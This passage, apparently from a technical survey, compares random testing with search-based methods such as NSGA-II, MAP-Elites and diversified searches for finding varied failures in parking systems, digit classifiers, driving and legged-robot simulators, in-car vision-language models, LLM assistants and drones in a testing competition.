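| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Method B covers the failure region better than Method A, with a fifteenth as many failures. Finding a thousand more failures between 0.1 and 0.3 would not improve Method A's coverage score.

Sorokin and colleagues say that the size of the test set does not affect the measure. That is true of duplicates and near-duplicates, but an extra failure can lower the average distance and never raise it, so a method that finds more failures starts with an advantage.

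The measure also suits random testing in one respect, because an even grid counts each part of the failure region according to its volume, and uniform random testing finds failures in the same proportions. A tester who cared more about severe failures, or about situations common in real car parks, would need to weight the known failures differently. The distances combine metres per second with seconds, so they depend on how each parameter is scaled and are comparable only within one experiment.

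### Four methods on the parking system

Besides random testing and NSGA-II, the researchers ran a version of NSGA-II modified to spread its tests more widely. This version adds a third fitness function, the distance from a test to an archive of earlier ones, which the search tries to maximise. A test enters the archive only if it is far enough from every test already in it. Each round, the search also replaces the worst tests with random ones, a step called repopulation. Both techniques come from DeepJanus, a tool that searches for the border between passing and failing inputs.

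The fourth method was OMOPSO, a particle swarm algorithm. Each of its 40 particles is a test that moves through the search space with its own velocity. The algorithm adjusts this velocity towards good positions that the particle and the rest of the swarm have found. A setting called inertia determines how strongly a particle keeps to its previous course. The researchers lowered it during the run so that the swarm explored widely at first and then converged.

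The distances in the table are averages over the ten repetitions, but the failure counts are from the one run of each method that the researchers plotted.

| Method | Average distance, loosest oracle | Middle | Strictest | Failures in plotted run, loosest | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 | 89 | 10 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 | 429 | 111 |
| Diversified NSGA-II | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 | 137 | 69 |
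| Particle swarm | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 | 57 | 5 |

Under the loosest oracle, NSGA-II found nearly five times as many failures as random testing, but the average distance from a known failure to the nearest one found was three times as large. In the plots, NSGA-II's 429 failures form tight groups, while the 89 from random testing are scattered through the whole failure region. Random testing was also more consistent between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.004 in its average distance, compared with 0.055 for NSGA-II. This matters to a tester who can do only one set of 2,000 runs.

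For a tester who wants severe failures to study, NSGA-II is still a much better choice than random testing. Under the strictest oracle, it found 111 failures, while random testing found 10. In the plotted runs, the particle swarm found fewer failures than random testing under both the loosest and the strictest oracle, and its coverage was also worse.

The diversified version of NSGA-II found two thirds fewer failures than NSGA-II under the loosest oracle but had better coverage. It closed 49 percent of the coverage gap between NSGA-II and random testing under that oracle, 57 percent under the middle one and 75 percent under the strictest. It had not overtaken random testing under any of the three by the end of the budget.

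The order could be different with smaller budgets. Random testing overtook plain NSGA-II after about 300 runs. It overtook the diversified version after about 500 runs under the middle oracle and about 1,500 under the strictest. A tester with a detailed simulator and a budget of a few hundred runs might therefore have had no reason to prefer random testing, even for coverage.

Sorokin and colleagues also compared how soon each method found its first failure. Under the strictest oracle, NSGA-II needed 3.4 rounds on average and random testing needed 10. Under the loosest, NSGA-II needed 1.5 and random testing needed 5, but the 5 is hard to explain if a round means 40 runs for both methods. When 3.6 percent of scenarios fail, about 77 percent of random batches of 40 contain a failure, so random testing should usually succeed in its first or second round. NSGA-II's advantage under the strictest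 oracle is more believable, because random testing should need about seven rounds on average there.

### When failures become rare

Random testing's lead shrinks as the oracle gets stricter. NSGA-II's average distance is 3.2 times that of random testing under the loosest oracle, 2 times under the middle one and 1.6 times under the strictest, where 0.4 percent of the grid fails. Under the strictest oracle, the difference is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.084).

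This does not show that the two methods cover rare failures equally well. If one repetition of each method is picked at random, random testing has the better coverage 77 percent of the time. Ten repetitions are too few to establish a difference of that size when results vary so much. Random testing also had better coverage than the particle swarm 77 percent of the time, and that difference was barely significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.049).

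The narrowing occurs because random testing finds failures in proportion to their share of the search space, about 72 in 2,000 runs under the loosest oracle and about 8 under the strictest. Eight points are too few to represent a region well, even if they are evenly spread. If only 0.04 percent of scenarios failed, random testing would find no failures, and so have zero coverage, in 45 percent of 2,000-run campaigns. The parking experiment did not test failure rates that low, so it leaves open whether NSGA-II would take the lead there.

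### The digit classifier

The second experiment tested a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers started from 20 images of a 5 that the network classified correctly. They represented each image as curves, moved points on those curves slightly, and converted the result back into a 28-by-28-pixel image. One fitness function was the network's confidence in the correct digit minus its highest confidence in any other digit. The other was the average brightness of the strokes, since faint digits are harder to read.

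A test failed if the confidence difference fell below −0.5, −0.7 or −0.95, depending on the oracle. Each method had 1,000 runs, and a grid of 1,000 images provided the known failures.

Random testing's advantage was clearer than in the parking experiment. It covered the failure region better in about 98 percent of pairs against both NSGA-II and the swarm, and in 92 or 93 percent against diversified NSGA-II, with little change between oracles. Sorokin and colleagues report that, across the two experiments, random testing was significantly better in 11 of 12 comparisons with NSGA-II or the swarm. The exception was the comparison with NSGA-II under the strictest parking oracle.

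The digit experiment is a weaker test of search than the parking one. Even under the strictest oracle, 18 percent of the grid failed, so random testing would find about 180 failures in its 1,000 runs on average. The brightness function may also have made NSGA-II less effective. The oracle doesn't depend on brightness, so the algorithm could keep a very faint digit that the network read correctly, just because no other test was fainter.

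### The dimension argument

Sorokin and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why Pareto search should cover failures poorly, whatever the system. It has four steps:

1. The search optimises several fitness functions at once and looks for Pareto optimal tests, those that no other test dominates.
2. The oracle fails a whole area of possible scores. With two fitness functions and a threshold on each, every pair of scores below both thresholds is a failure.
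3. The Pareto front has at least one dimension fewer than that area. With two fitness functions it is at most a curve, because for any given distance score, only the best speed score belongs to it.
4. If no parameter or fitness function is redundant, the same holds for inputs. The failure region has as many dimensions as the search space, while the Pareto optimal tests have at least one fewer. In the parking test they form at most a surface inside a three-dimensional region.

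The conclusion is that Pareto optimal tests cannot cover the failure region well. Suppose the region is a square with sides of length 1, and the Pareto optimal tests lie along one edge. Points in the square are on average 0.5 from that edge, so their average distance to the nearest test is at least 0.5, even with a million tests. With a hundred tests placed at random in the square, that average falls to about 0.05.

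The third step is sound. The fourth needs a stronger condition than the one given, because the fitness functions can give every scenario in part of the search space the same best possible scores. Those scenarios are then all Pareto optimal, and together they fill a volume. For example, a plain minimum distance is zero in every collision. The parking experiment partly avoids this problem because its distance score also depends on the pedestrian's position.

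The larger difficulty is that the argument concerns the Pareto optimal tests, but in the experiment the researchers measured coverage with every failure that NSGA-II found in all 50 rounds, including those that later tests dominated. Those failures need not lie on any surface. The number of dimensions also does not distinguish the methods by itself, since any finite set of tests is a set of separate points. Coverage depends on how far apart the points are and which parts of the region they leave empty.

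The particle swarm's results suggest that this argument does not fully explain NSGA-II's average distance. The swarm also searches for Pareto optimal tests, so the argument applies to it equally, but under the loosest oracle its average distance was less than half of NSGA-II's, with fewer than a seventh of the failures. The argument also does not explain the trend across oracles. As an oracle gets stricter, the failure region shrinks towards the best scores, so the front should lie closer to all of it, but NSGA-II's average distance rose from 0.231 to 0.438 and its standard deviation from 0.055 to 0.225. This may be because NSGA-II settled in one part of the region and, in some repetitions, missed other parts entirely.

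Other experiments also suggest that genetic search settles on similar tests. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) tracked the diversity of NSGA-II's tests on three neural networks. Diversity peaked within the first ten hours, then fell and levelled off between 0.002 and 0.004, while a diversified version of the algorithm reached averages between 0.016 and 0.185. *DreamTest* (2026) describes a case in a driving simulator where less accurate surrogate models led a genetic search to more kinds of failure. The models' inconsistent predictions helped the search leave areas where many failures were already known.

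The argument therefore gives a good reason not to report only the Pareto optimal tests at the end of a search. It does not prove that Pareto search covers failures worse than random testing if the tester keeps every failure found along the way. The evidence for that comes from two experiments, both in search spaces small enough to map. A budget of 2,000 tests amounts to about 13 per axis in three dimensions but only about two in ten dimensions, where random testing also leaves large gaps.

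### Studies in which genetic search was more diverse

Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021) found the opposite in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*. They tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, with a pedestrian crossing the road. Limited to 200 runs, their genetic algorithm found twice as many collisions as random testing, and the collisions differed more from one another. The average distance from one failing test to the others ranged from 4.1 to 4.7 for the genetic algorithm and from 3.2 to 4.2 for random testing.

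Their algorithm merged three goals into one score, so it was not a Pareto search. It also skipped recombination and mutated tests with a probability of 95 percent, which probably kept it from settling quickly. The search space was larger too, with at least a dozen parameters, including the pedestrian's path, the weather, the time of day and the colour of clothing or vehicles. Many of the failures did not recur when the researchers reran the same scenario, so some of the differences may be noise.

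Ebadi and colleagues also used a different measure. They measured diversity, which is how far the failures lie from one another, and it can be high even when coverage is poor. Suppose every value between 0 and 1 is a failure. Five tests at 0 and five at 1 have an average pairwise distance of 0.56, while ten evenly spaced tests have only 0.37. But the evenly spaced tests are ten times better by Coverage Inverted Distance, where lower is better, scoring 0.025 against 0.25, because the tests at the ends leave the middle empty.

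Search has not always scored higher on diversity than random testing, either. Humeniuk and colleagues, whose work the parking study cites, found that random testing produced more diverse tests of a lane-keeping system than NSGA-II did. Their tool, AmbieGen, already had diversity as one of its two fitness functions, according to *Modelling and Search-Based Testing of Robot Controllers Using Enzymatic Numerical P Systems* (2023). In *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (2024), a search with a built-in diversity mechanism spread its tests about as widely as random testing did. In *Dynasto* (2026), which concerns driving software, genetic search found slightly more distinct failure patterns than random search, but the difference was not significant.

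### Vision-language models inside the car

The strongest recent result in favour of search comes from *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, July 2026). The paper tests models that look at a camera image of a car's interior and report, for example, whether the driver wears a seat belt or a child seat faces backwards. The researchers rendered artificial cabin scenes from parameters such as the driver's height and expression, the lighting and the position of luggage, then compared a genetic algorithm with random testing on two tasks. Five models answered fixed questions about the scene, and three of them also wrote captions.

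Search had better coverage in five of the eight comparisons, and the other three were ties at 100 percent. In question answering the differences were at most about two percentage points. In captioning they were sometimes very large:

| Model writing captions | Coverage, search | Coverage, random | Tests per run, search | Tests per run, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 83% | 38% | 180 | 124 |
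| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 24% | 167 | 113 |
| MoonDream2 | 79% | 74% | 157 | 89 |

One difference from the parking study is that this algorithm was designed for diversity from the start, with a fitness function that rewarded scenes unlike earlier ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because diversified NSGA-II had a similar function and still did worse than random testing on the parking system.

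The number of failures probably matters more. Search ran more tests in the same time, and a larger share of them failed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the published failure rates on either side of the oracle's threshold imply roughly 32 to 97 failures per run for search and 5 to 31 for random testing. On MoonDream2, both methods made the model fail about equally often, and their coverage was nearly equal too. This agrees with the parking results, where random testing did best when it found dozens of failures and lost most of its lead when it found about ten.

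Coverage also means something different here. The researchers had no map of all failures, so they pooled the failures from both methods, grouped similar scenes into clusters, and counted the share of clusters that each method reached. A kind of failure that neither method found has no cluster, so a method can score 100 percent coverage and still miss part of the failure region. The method that finds more failures also has more influence on where the clusters lie, which favours search, much as an even grid favours random testing.

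### How much the number of failures matters

Two studies of AI assistants, including some that suggest restaurants and other places to drivers, help distinguish the number of failures from their variety. The first, *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), grouped the pooled failures into clusters and compared the share that NSGA-II and random testing each reached. On an open-source navigation assistant running on GPT-5-Chat, NSGA-II reached 96 percent of the clusters and random testing 87 percent. In a separate test of whether language models give unsafe answers, random testing reached more clusters on weaker models, where failures are easy to trigger. On DeepSeek-V3, for example, it reached 89 percent and NSGA-II 79 percent. On GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to make fail, NSGA-II was slightly ahead, with 98 percent against 96 percent.

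A follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), compared equally large samples of failures from each method. For the same navigation assistant running on GPT-5, search now reached 81 percent and random testing 88. The model version, time limit and clustering method had also changed, so equal sampling may not fully explain the reversal, but the result suggests that much of search's earlier lead came from having more failures.

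The follow-up also tested an archive and repopulation like those in the parking study. Averaged over five systems, coverage was 72 percent for plain search, 77 or 78 percent for the two diversified versions and 78 percent for random testing. The better diversified version draws several random candidates for each place it refills and keeps the one farthest from the archive. On an industrial navigation assistant from BMW, this version reached 99 percent coverage and found 147 failures on average. Random testing and plain search both reached 94 percent, with averages of about 125 and 196 failures respectively.

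Comparing equal-sized samples of failures shows how varied each method's failures are. But a tester keeps every failure, so a method with less varied failures can cover more in total by finding more of them. The parking study compared the complete sets, and random testing covered more despite finding far fewer failures.

A tester therefore needs to know roughly how many failures random testing would find within the budget, and can estimate this from an opening batch of random tests. With 200 of the 2,000 parking runs, the tester would expect about seven failures under the loosest oracle, enough to suggest that random testing would find dozens over the full budget. Under the strictest oracle, there is a 45 percent chance that the batch would contain no failures. Seeing none would be a reason to try a diversified search for the remaining 1,800 runs. None of these studies tested such a rule,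 and the parking results give no exact point at which to switch.

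## Legged robots and lane keeping: keeping the worst case of every kind

The diversified searches in the parking study and the work on AI assistants kept tests different by measuring the distance between them. An engineer cannot learn from that distance how two failures differ. In MAP-Elites, an algorithm Mouret and Clune published in 2015, the tester first chooses which differences matter, such as the number of bends in a road. The search then looks for the most critical test of each kind.

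### One test per cell

Suppose a car has to stay in its lane and every test is a road. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a few descriptive features, such as the number of bends and the radius of the tightest one.
2. The tester divides the range of each feature into bins. Every combination of bins is a cell, and the cells together form the feature map.
3. The simulator runs an opening set of roads, and each goes into the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, only the more critical one stays.
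4. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random and mutates its road slightly.
5. The simulator runs the new road. It takes its cell if the cell is empty or if it is worse for the car than the occupant. Otherwise the algorithm drops it.
6. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the budget is gone.

In a lane four metres wide, the fitness function could be the smallest value of 2 − d during the run, where d is the distance in metres between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane. The cell for roads with three bends and a tightest radius of 20 to 30 metres holds a road that scores 0.8. A mutant in the same cell scores 0.3 and replaces it. Another mutant has five bends and scores 1.6. The car handled that road easily, but the road stays because its cell was empty.

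The algorithm therefore favors criticality within a cell and coverage across cells. In NSGA-II, an easy road with five bends would probably lose its place to a dangerous one with three. Here the two roads are in different cells, so neither can replace the other, and because step 4 doesn't use scores, both are equally likely to produce offspring. A descendant of the easy road may be the first dangerous road with five bends.

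MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity algorithm. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) used such algorithms to find weaknesses in football-playing agents and language models, and *DéjàQ* (2026) used MAP-Elites to evolve training problems for language models.

### DeepHyperion

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) brought the algorithm to the testing of learned systems. It tested a network that reads handwritten digits and a simulated car whose steering network has to keep it in the right-hand lane.

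They wanted features that people would recognise, so they rated 440 random roads by hand. They settled on how gentle the bends were, how complex the road was and how many directions it covered, then looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The best formulas had correlations of 0.58 to 0.66 with those ratings. For digits, they dropped smoothness because they often disagreed about it and no formula matched their ratings. For the car, they added two features of its driving, the variation in steering angle and the average distance from the lane centre.

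Each map had two features with up to 25 bins each, or at most 625 cells. A search lasted ten hours for the car and one hour for the digits. The main baseline was DeepJanus, the tool from which the parking study took its archive. In the map of the two driving features, DeepHyperion filled about 112 cells on average and found failures in 53 of them, while DeepJanus found failures in about five cells. DeepHyperion produced 183 failures in total in these searches, compared with 5 for DeepJanus.

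This comparison favors DeepHyperion. DeepJanus is designed to find the border between passing and failing tests rather than to accumulate failures. The comparison also scored both tools on the map that DeepHyperion is designed to fill, and it did not include random testing.

The results also depended heavily on the features. The searches produced about 140 failures or more on every map, but on the least productive road map these fell in only 10.5 cells on average, which is at least 13 failures per failing cell.

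Later researchers reused these maps. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) describes tests of one driving model in two simulators, with roads grouped by number of turns and maximum curvature. A drone version of DeepHyperion also entered the competition described in the next section.

### How much of a map 200 runs can fill

Two features with ten bins each give 100 cells, and four give 10,000. Each run can fill at most one cell, so 200 runs can fill at most 2 percent of the larger map.

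| Features | Cells | Most that 200 runs can fill | Runs for 20 tests per cell | Time at 30 s a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 2,000 | 17 hours |
| 3 | 1,000 | 20% | 20,000 | 7 days |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2% | 200,000 | 10 weeks |

The budget also leaves too few tests in the cells that do get filled. If 200 tests landed in cells at random, they would fill about 87 of the 100 cells, with an average of 2.3 tests in each filled cell. In the larger map they would fill about 198, so nearly every test would have a cell to itself. The algorithm would then hardly ever compare two tests, so it would no longer favour critical ones. Even the smaller map gets too few tests per cell. If a tenth of the possible tests in a cell fail, there is an 81 percent chance that two tests will both pass and miss the failure, compared with a 12 percent chance for 20 tests.

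In *VoxelSBFL*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) worked with budgets of this size when they adapted DeepHyperion to robot arms controlled by learned models, which take camera images and written instructions as input. Their map divided an object's possible starting positions into a 25 × 25 grid, and they ran 200 or 400 scenes per search, enough to fill at most 32 or 64 percent of the cells. A full map mattered less to them than it would to a safety tester, because they wanted a varied mix of successes and failures to predict later failures from.

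A nearly full map can still lack its worst cell. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove that the share of cells visited does not by itself limit how bad the worst unvisited cell can be. They also ran MAP-Elites on an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they set themselves. It had filled 29 percent of the grid after 200 evaluations and 96 percent after 2,000, when the worst unfilled cell still had 62 percent of the maximum severity.

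Placing tests in that grid at random would have filled about 29 and 97 percent of its cells, so the search had no advantage in coverage there. The search should cover more than random testing where random inputs cluster in a few cells, for example if most random roads have a moderate number of bends.

Evidence from learned control software is mixed. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced quality-diversity search for software that learns to act by trial and error. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with random testing and four others, giving each 12 hours per system. On a driving agent in CARLA, the quality-diversity method had time for about 2,200 runs in a space of 63 parameters. It caused 195 crashes on average, while random testing caused 157 and the most productive method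 caused 291. But its crashes formed only 4.2 clusters of similar behaviour, compared with 6.2 for random testing.

On a simulated walking robot, the quality-diversity method completed 132,000 runs in the time available and reached 16.4 clusters. Random testing reached 15.8 with more than three times as many runs. This roughly fits the idea that a map needs a large budget, but the results varied widely between the five repetitions. Across all three systems in the study, Kang and colleagues found no significant difference in behavioural variety between the two methods.

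### Four million runs on rough ground

With a very fast simulator, a tester can fill a bigger map. In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) looked for terrain where the walking software of Cassie, a two-legged robot, fails. Cassie has 20 seconds to cross 16 metres. Each terrain combines eight bumps or hollows, each with eight parameters, so 64 numbers describe it.

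The features describe what goes wrong. During each run, the researchers add up five penalties: errors in forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate, hard contact between feet and ground, and stumbles, in which a foot hits a vertical surface. Each penalty's share of the total is one feature, divided into ten bins. A sixth feature records whether the pelvis hit the ground. This gives 10⁵ × 2 = 200,000 cells, but the five shares must add up to 1, so only about 3,500 cells can be filled.

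Tiny differences at the start can change how the robot fails, so the researchers ran each terrain 20 times. The fitness of a terrain S is

f(S) = Σⱼ mean(penⱼ) − Σⱼ std(penⱼ) − 2u,

where penⱼ is the total of penalty j in a run, and the mean and standard deviation are over the 20 runs. If the pelvis hit the ground in at least one run, u is the share of runs in which it did not, and otherwise u is zero. The first term rewards difficult terrain, and the other two reward terrain on which the robot keeps failing in the same way.

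The search used CMA-MAE, a descendant of MAP-Elites that adapts its mutations to what has worked so far. Each round tried 200 terrains in 4,000 runs, which took 30 seconds on two graphics cards. After 1,000 rounds, about eight hours and four million runs, the search had kept 930 terrains, 598 of them with a pelvis collision. Those 930 terrains fill less than half a percent of the nominal map but about 27 percent of the cells that can exist. In CARLA, where a run takes 30 seconds, four million runs would take almost four years.

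On one terrain, Cassie fell from a high platform and landed on its pelvis. On another, it kept veering to one side while crossing a narrow platform, but only when the platform had a particular width. The researchers had not expected this, and they doubt that hand-made terrain would have revealed it. A second search, on the four-legged robot ANYmal, kept 1,129 terrains. On one of them, the robot straddled an obstacle with two legs and kept hitting it with a third.

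Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues then retrained both robots with equal amounts of practice on different terrain. The table gives the percentage of runs without a serious collision on each type of terrain. The map terrain in these tests was new to the robots.

| Terrain used for retraining | Cassie: hand-made | Cassie: hard random | Cassie: from the map | ANYmal: hand-made | ANYmal: hard random | ANYmal: from the map |
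|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made only | 99.7 | 92.8 | 74.3 | 97.1 | 86.5 | 59.8 |
| Half hard random | 98.4 | 98.2 | 87.6 | 97.6 | 95.4 | 87.6 |
| Half from the map | 99.9 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 | 91.4 |

The hard random columns are the most convincing evidence for the map, because robots that practised on such terrain had an advantage there and still did slightly worse than robots that practised on terrain from the map. The study has no similar comparison for finding failures. It did not include four million runs on random terrain, so nobody knows how many of the 930 cells random testing would have reached.

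They also did not check that a robot could cross every terrain, so some failures may be what Li and colleagues call false rejection. Cassie's 95.7 percent success rate after retraining suggests that most of the terrain was at least survivable, but a robot that gets stuck in front of an obstacle without falling also counts as a success in this table.

### What the cells should describe

The number of bends describes the input, the variation in steering describes the car's behaviour, and the penalty shares describe the damage. A tester can work out input features without running anything, so a search could skip a road whose cell already holds plenty of failures. Behavioural features require a full run, but they can distinguish two similar roads on which the car drives quite differently.

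Zohdinasab and colleagues found failures in the most cells when both of the map's features were behavioural. This may be partly because one of those features was the car's average distance from the lane centre, which is closely related to leaving the lane, the oracle's criterion for failure.

Features measured during a run can also vary between runs on the same terrain. If a terrain lands in a different cell each time, its place on the map means little. The legged-robot study addresses this by running each terrain 20 times, but a tester with a budget of 200 runs could then test only ten terrains.

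Researchers have not agreed on what makes two tests different. To measure diversity, some studies in the survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) count types of critical scenario, while others count clusters, average the distances between features, or compare collision angles and speeds. A method's high diversity score in one study may therefore not predict its score in another.

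A search can make diversity a fitness function of its own instead of using cells, as diversified NSGA-II did on the parking system. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) did this in *The Pursuit of Diversity* and found up to 83 percent more distinct failures of a self-driving car than a search for failures alone.

### Counting scene, action and violation together

A lane change is dangerous when the next lane is occupied, but counting scenes and actions separately can hide that. Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, counted combinations of scene and action. Their tool, Causal-Fuzzer, divides the area around the tested car into 32 zones and records at each moment which of them contain another vehicle. It also records whether the car is accelerating, braking, turning left, turning right or driving steadily, and whether the tested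 car or another vehicle has caused a collision.

A statistical method called LiNGAM estimates which of these 39 yes-or-no variables influence which others during the run. It produces a graph with arrows from scene to action and from both to violation. The search keeps a test if it causes a violation or has a new pattern of arrows, though a new scene–action pattern counts only if the test is more critical than its parent. Half the time the search mutates tests at random, and otherwise it mostly changes the vehicles that seem to influence the tested car most.

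The researchers tested Apollo in four traffic situations, with two ten-hour runs per method in each. A violation was a collision or a failure to reach the destination. The table gives averages over the four situations.

| Method | Violations | Scene–action patterns | Scene–action–violation patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 7.5 | 111.1 | 5.6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.4 | 132.6 | 6.8 |
| DoppelTest | 42.4 | 150.1 | 5.5 |
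| Causal-Fuzzer | 98.4 | 183.3 | 12.9 |

The last column is the best guide to variety. DoppelTest caused almost six times as many violations as random mutation, but the number of distinct patterns was no higher. On the simple lane-following task, it caused 77 violations and random mutation caused 7, yet both produced seven patterns. Causal-Fuzzer did better on both counts, but the 134 percent rise in violation diversity that Tang and colleagues report is relative to DoppelTest. Relative to AV-Fuzzer, the best of the other methods on this measure, the rise is about 91 percent.

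Counting patterns seems to have contributed less than choosing which vehicles to change. Removing the pattern count from the search reduced the number of distinct scene–action–violation patterns from 12.9 to 11.0, while replacing the targeted mutations with random ones reduced it to 7.9. The word "causal" needs some caution, because LiNGAM assumes linear effects and continuous noise, but these variables are all yes or no. The same patterns both guide the search and score it, so a separate measure of variety would have been stronger evidence.

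### Letting a network describe the tests

*Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) changes how the search represents tests for a drone that has to stay more than 1.5 metres from obstacles and a car that has to keep its lane. Originally, 19 numbers described each arrangement of obstacles and 17 described each road. Many combinations were invalid or too easy, which wasted runs, and each drone test takes four to five minutes.

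The method, RILaST, has three stages. First, a genetic algorithm collects 10,000 tests that look difficult by a measure that is quick to compute without the full simulator. For the drone, this is the length of the route that a planning algorithm finds around the obstacles, and for the car it is the sharpest curve in the road. Next, a neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to turn each test into a new set of coordinates and back. Finally, a second genetic algorithm searches among the new coordinates, and the network converts each candidate into an ordinary test for the simulator.

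Because the network was trained mostly on difficult tests, even a random point in its coordinates tends to produce one. Humeniuk and Khomh report finding 3 to 4.6 times as many failures as the baseline methods, with high diversity. They measured diversity as the average distance between the inputs of failing tests, and left out behaviour because randomness in the simulator affects it.

The learned coordinates reflect an assumption about what is difficult. The network was trained on few simple layouts with short routes, so the search is less likely to produce one, even if the drone would mishandle it. The coordinates would also make a poor feature map. With only two bins each, 17 of them would give 131,072 cells, and none would have a name such as "three bends".

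### What a full map leaves out

The main objection to feature maps is that a full map shows variety in the chosen features, not the share of real failures found. Coverage Inverted Distance comes closer to measuring that share, but it requires a list of known failures. A cell can also hide a fault. Suppose the car leaves its lane on some roads with three bends because it steers too late, and on others because it misjudges a bend right after the start. If both kinds of road belong in the same cell, MAP-Elites keeps only the road with the worse result. Conversely, late steering alone might cause failures in thirty cells. The number of failing cells can therefore be higher or lower than the number of faults. Saving every failing test, including those MAP-Elites would discard, helps with hidden faults but doesn't stop one fault from being counted in many cells.

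Filling more cells does not guarantee finding more failures either. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026), one strategy placed a test in every cell of a grid. Random testing with a comparable budget revisited some cells and missed others, but still recorded slightly more failures. The grid strategy could only use fixed points, and random testing may have sampled more of the areas where the robot fails.

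Defenders of feature maps can reply that the features help engineers identify what kind of failure they have. Engineers can start debugging from "veers to one side on a narrow platform", but not from a list of 64 terrain parameters. This is a good reason to use a map while developers are still fixing the system, but it doesn't answer the objection for someone who has to judge whether the testing is complete.

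It takes several runs to show that a combination of features usually causes failures. To find such combinations, Zohdinasab and colleagues looked for cells in which more than 80 percent of the tests failed and the lower end of the confidence interval for the failure rate was above 65 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a cell needs at least eight tests to meet this standard, even if all of them fail. With 200 runs, a tester could therefore establish such a pattern in at most 25 cells.

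## The drone testing competition: scoring danger and variety together

In the yearly UAV (uncrewed aerial vehicle) Testing Competition, each team submits a program that generates tests for drones, and the organisers score the tests for both danger and variety. A drone version of DeepHyperion entered in 2024 with 200 runs per mission, enough to fill only a small feature map. The organisers changed the rules in 2025 and again in 2026, so a program's place depends partly on how that year's formula values variety.

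### Boxes in the drone's path

The system under test is PX4, an open-source autopilot, with an add-on module that uses a camera to steer the drone around obstacles. In each mission, a simulated drone follows a series of waypoints, and the generator may add up to four boxes but change nothing else (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, 2024). In 2025 the limit was three. The boxes must stand on the ground inside a marked rectangle, rise above the drone's flight height and not overlap. They must also leave a way through, so a generator cannot earn points by blocking the drone's path completely.

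A test is critical if the drone comes closer than 1.5 m to a box. Each generator could simulate 200 tests per mission in 2024, and the limit has been 100 since 2025. A thousand runs take about 100 hours, according to Shrinah and Bennett (2025), in *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation*, so these budgets come to about 20 and 10 hours. The generator then submits the critical tests it has found. The organisers run up to 20 of them again, several times each, because the same boxes do not always lead to the same flight. Each run earns points for its closest approach:

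| Closest approach | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 0.25 m | 5 |
| 0.25 m to under 1 m | 2 |
| 1 m to under 1.5 m | 1 |
| 1.5 m or more | 0 |

The score of a test is then

10 × average points / (number of boxes² × average flight time).

*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) gives the formulas for all three years, with flight time in minutes. Suppose the organisers run a two-box test five times, and the closest approaches are 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2 m. The points are 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1, which average 3. If the flights last three minutes on average, the test scores 10 × 3 / (4 × 3) = 2.5.

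The same flights would score 1.1 with three boxes and 0.6 with four. Even if the drone hit a box in every run, a four-box test would score only about 1, as much as a two-box test in which the drone mostly passed more than a metre away. Khatiri and colleagues use the number of boxes and the flight time to estimate how complex a test is. They regard two-box tests as more realistic and easier to set up in the real world. As a side effect, dividing by flight time lowers the score of layouts that send the drone on a long detour, even though detours are one way to make flights differ.

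### 2024: a penalty for similar flights

In the first edition, the organisers added up the scores of the tests they had run and gave every further test in the submission half the average score. They then multiplied the total by

1 − (similar tests / tests run).

Two tests counted as similar if the drone flew almost the same path in both. The organisers measured this with dynamic time warping, which pairs points along the two paths, allowing one flight to lag behind the other, and adds up the distances between the pairs.

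Suppose a tool submits 20 tests worth 2 points each, and five of them count as similar. The total falls from 40 to 30, which is what 15 distinct tests would have earned, so the similar ones add nothing. But if the five similar tests are worth 5 points each and the other fifteen are worth 1, the total again falls from 40 to 30, whereas the fifteen alone would have earned only 15. Repeating a severe failure could therefore still raise the score. A submission without critical tests scored zero, however varied its flights were.

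Six tools competed with a baseline on six missions:

| Tool | How it chose layouts | Tests submitted | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN-UAV | Generative neural network that learns from earlier runs | 414 | 53.69 |
| TUMB | Tree search that adds and adjusts one box at a time | 707 | 52.00 |
| CAMBA | Mutation of two boxes, guided by flight logs | 234 | 41.11 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | Feature map, as in MAP-Elites | 83 | 21.31 |
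| AmbieGen | Genetic algorithm guided by a path planner | 358 | 18.47 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | Greedy search for small clearances | 43 | 9.67 |
| TAIiST | Large language model | 88 | 5.81 |

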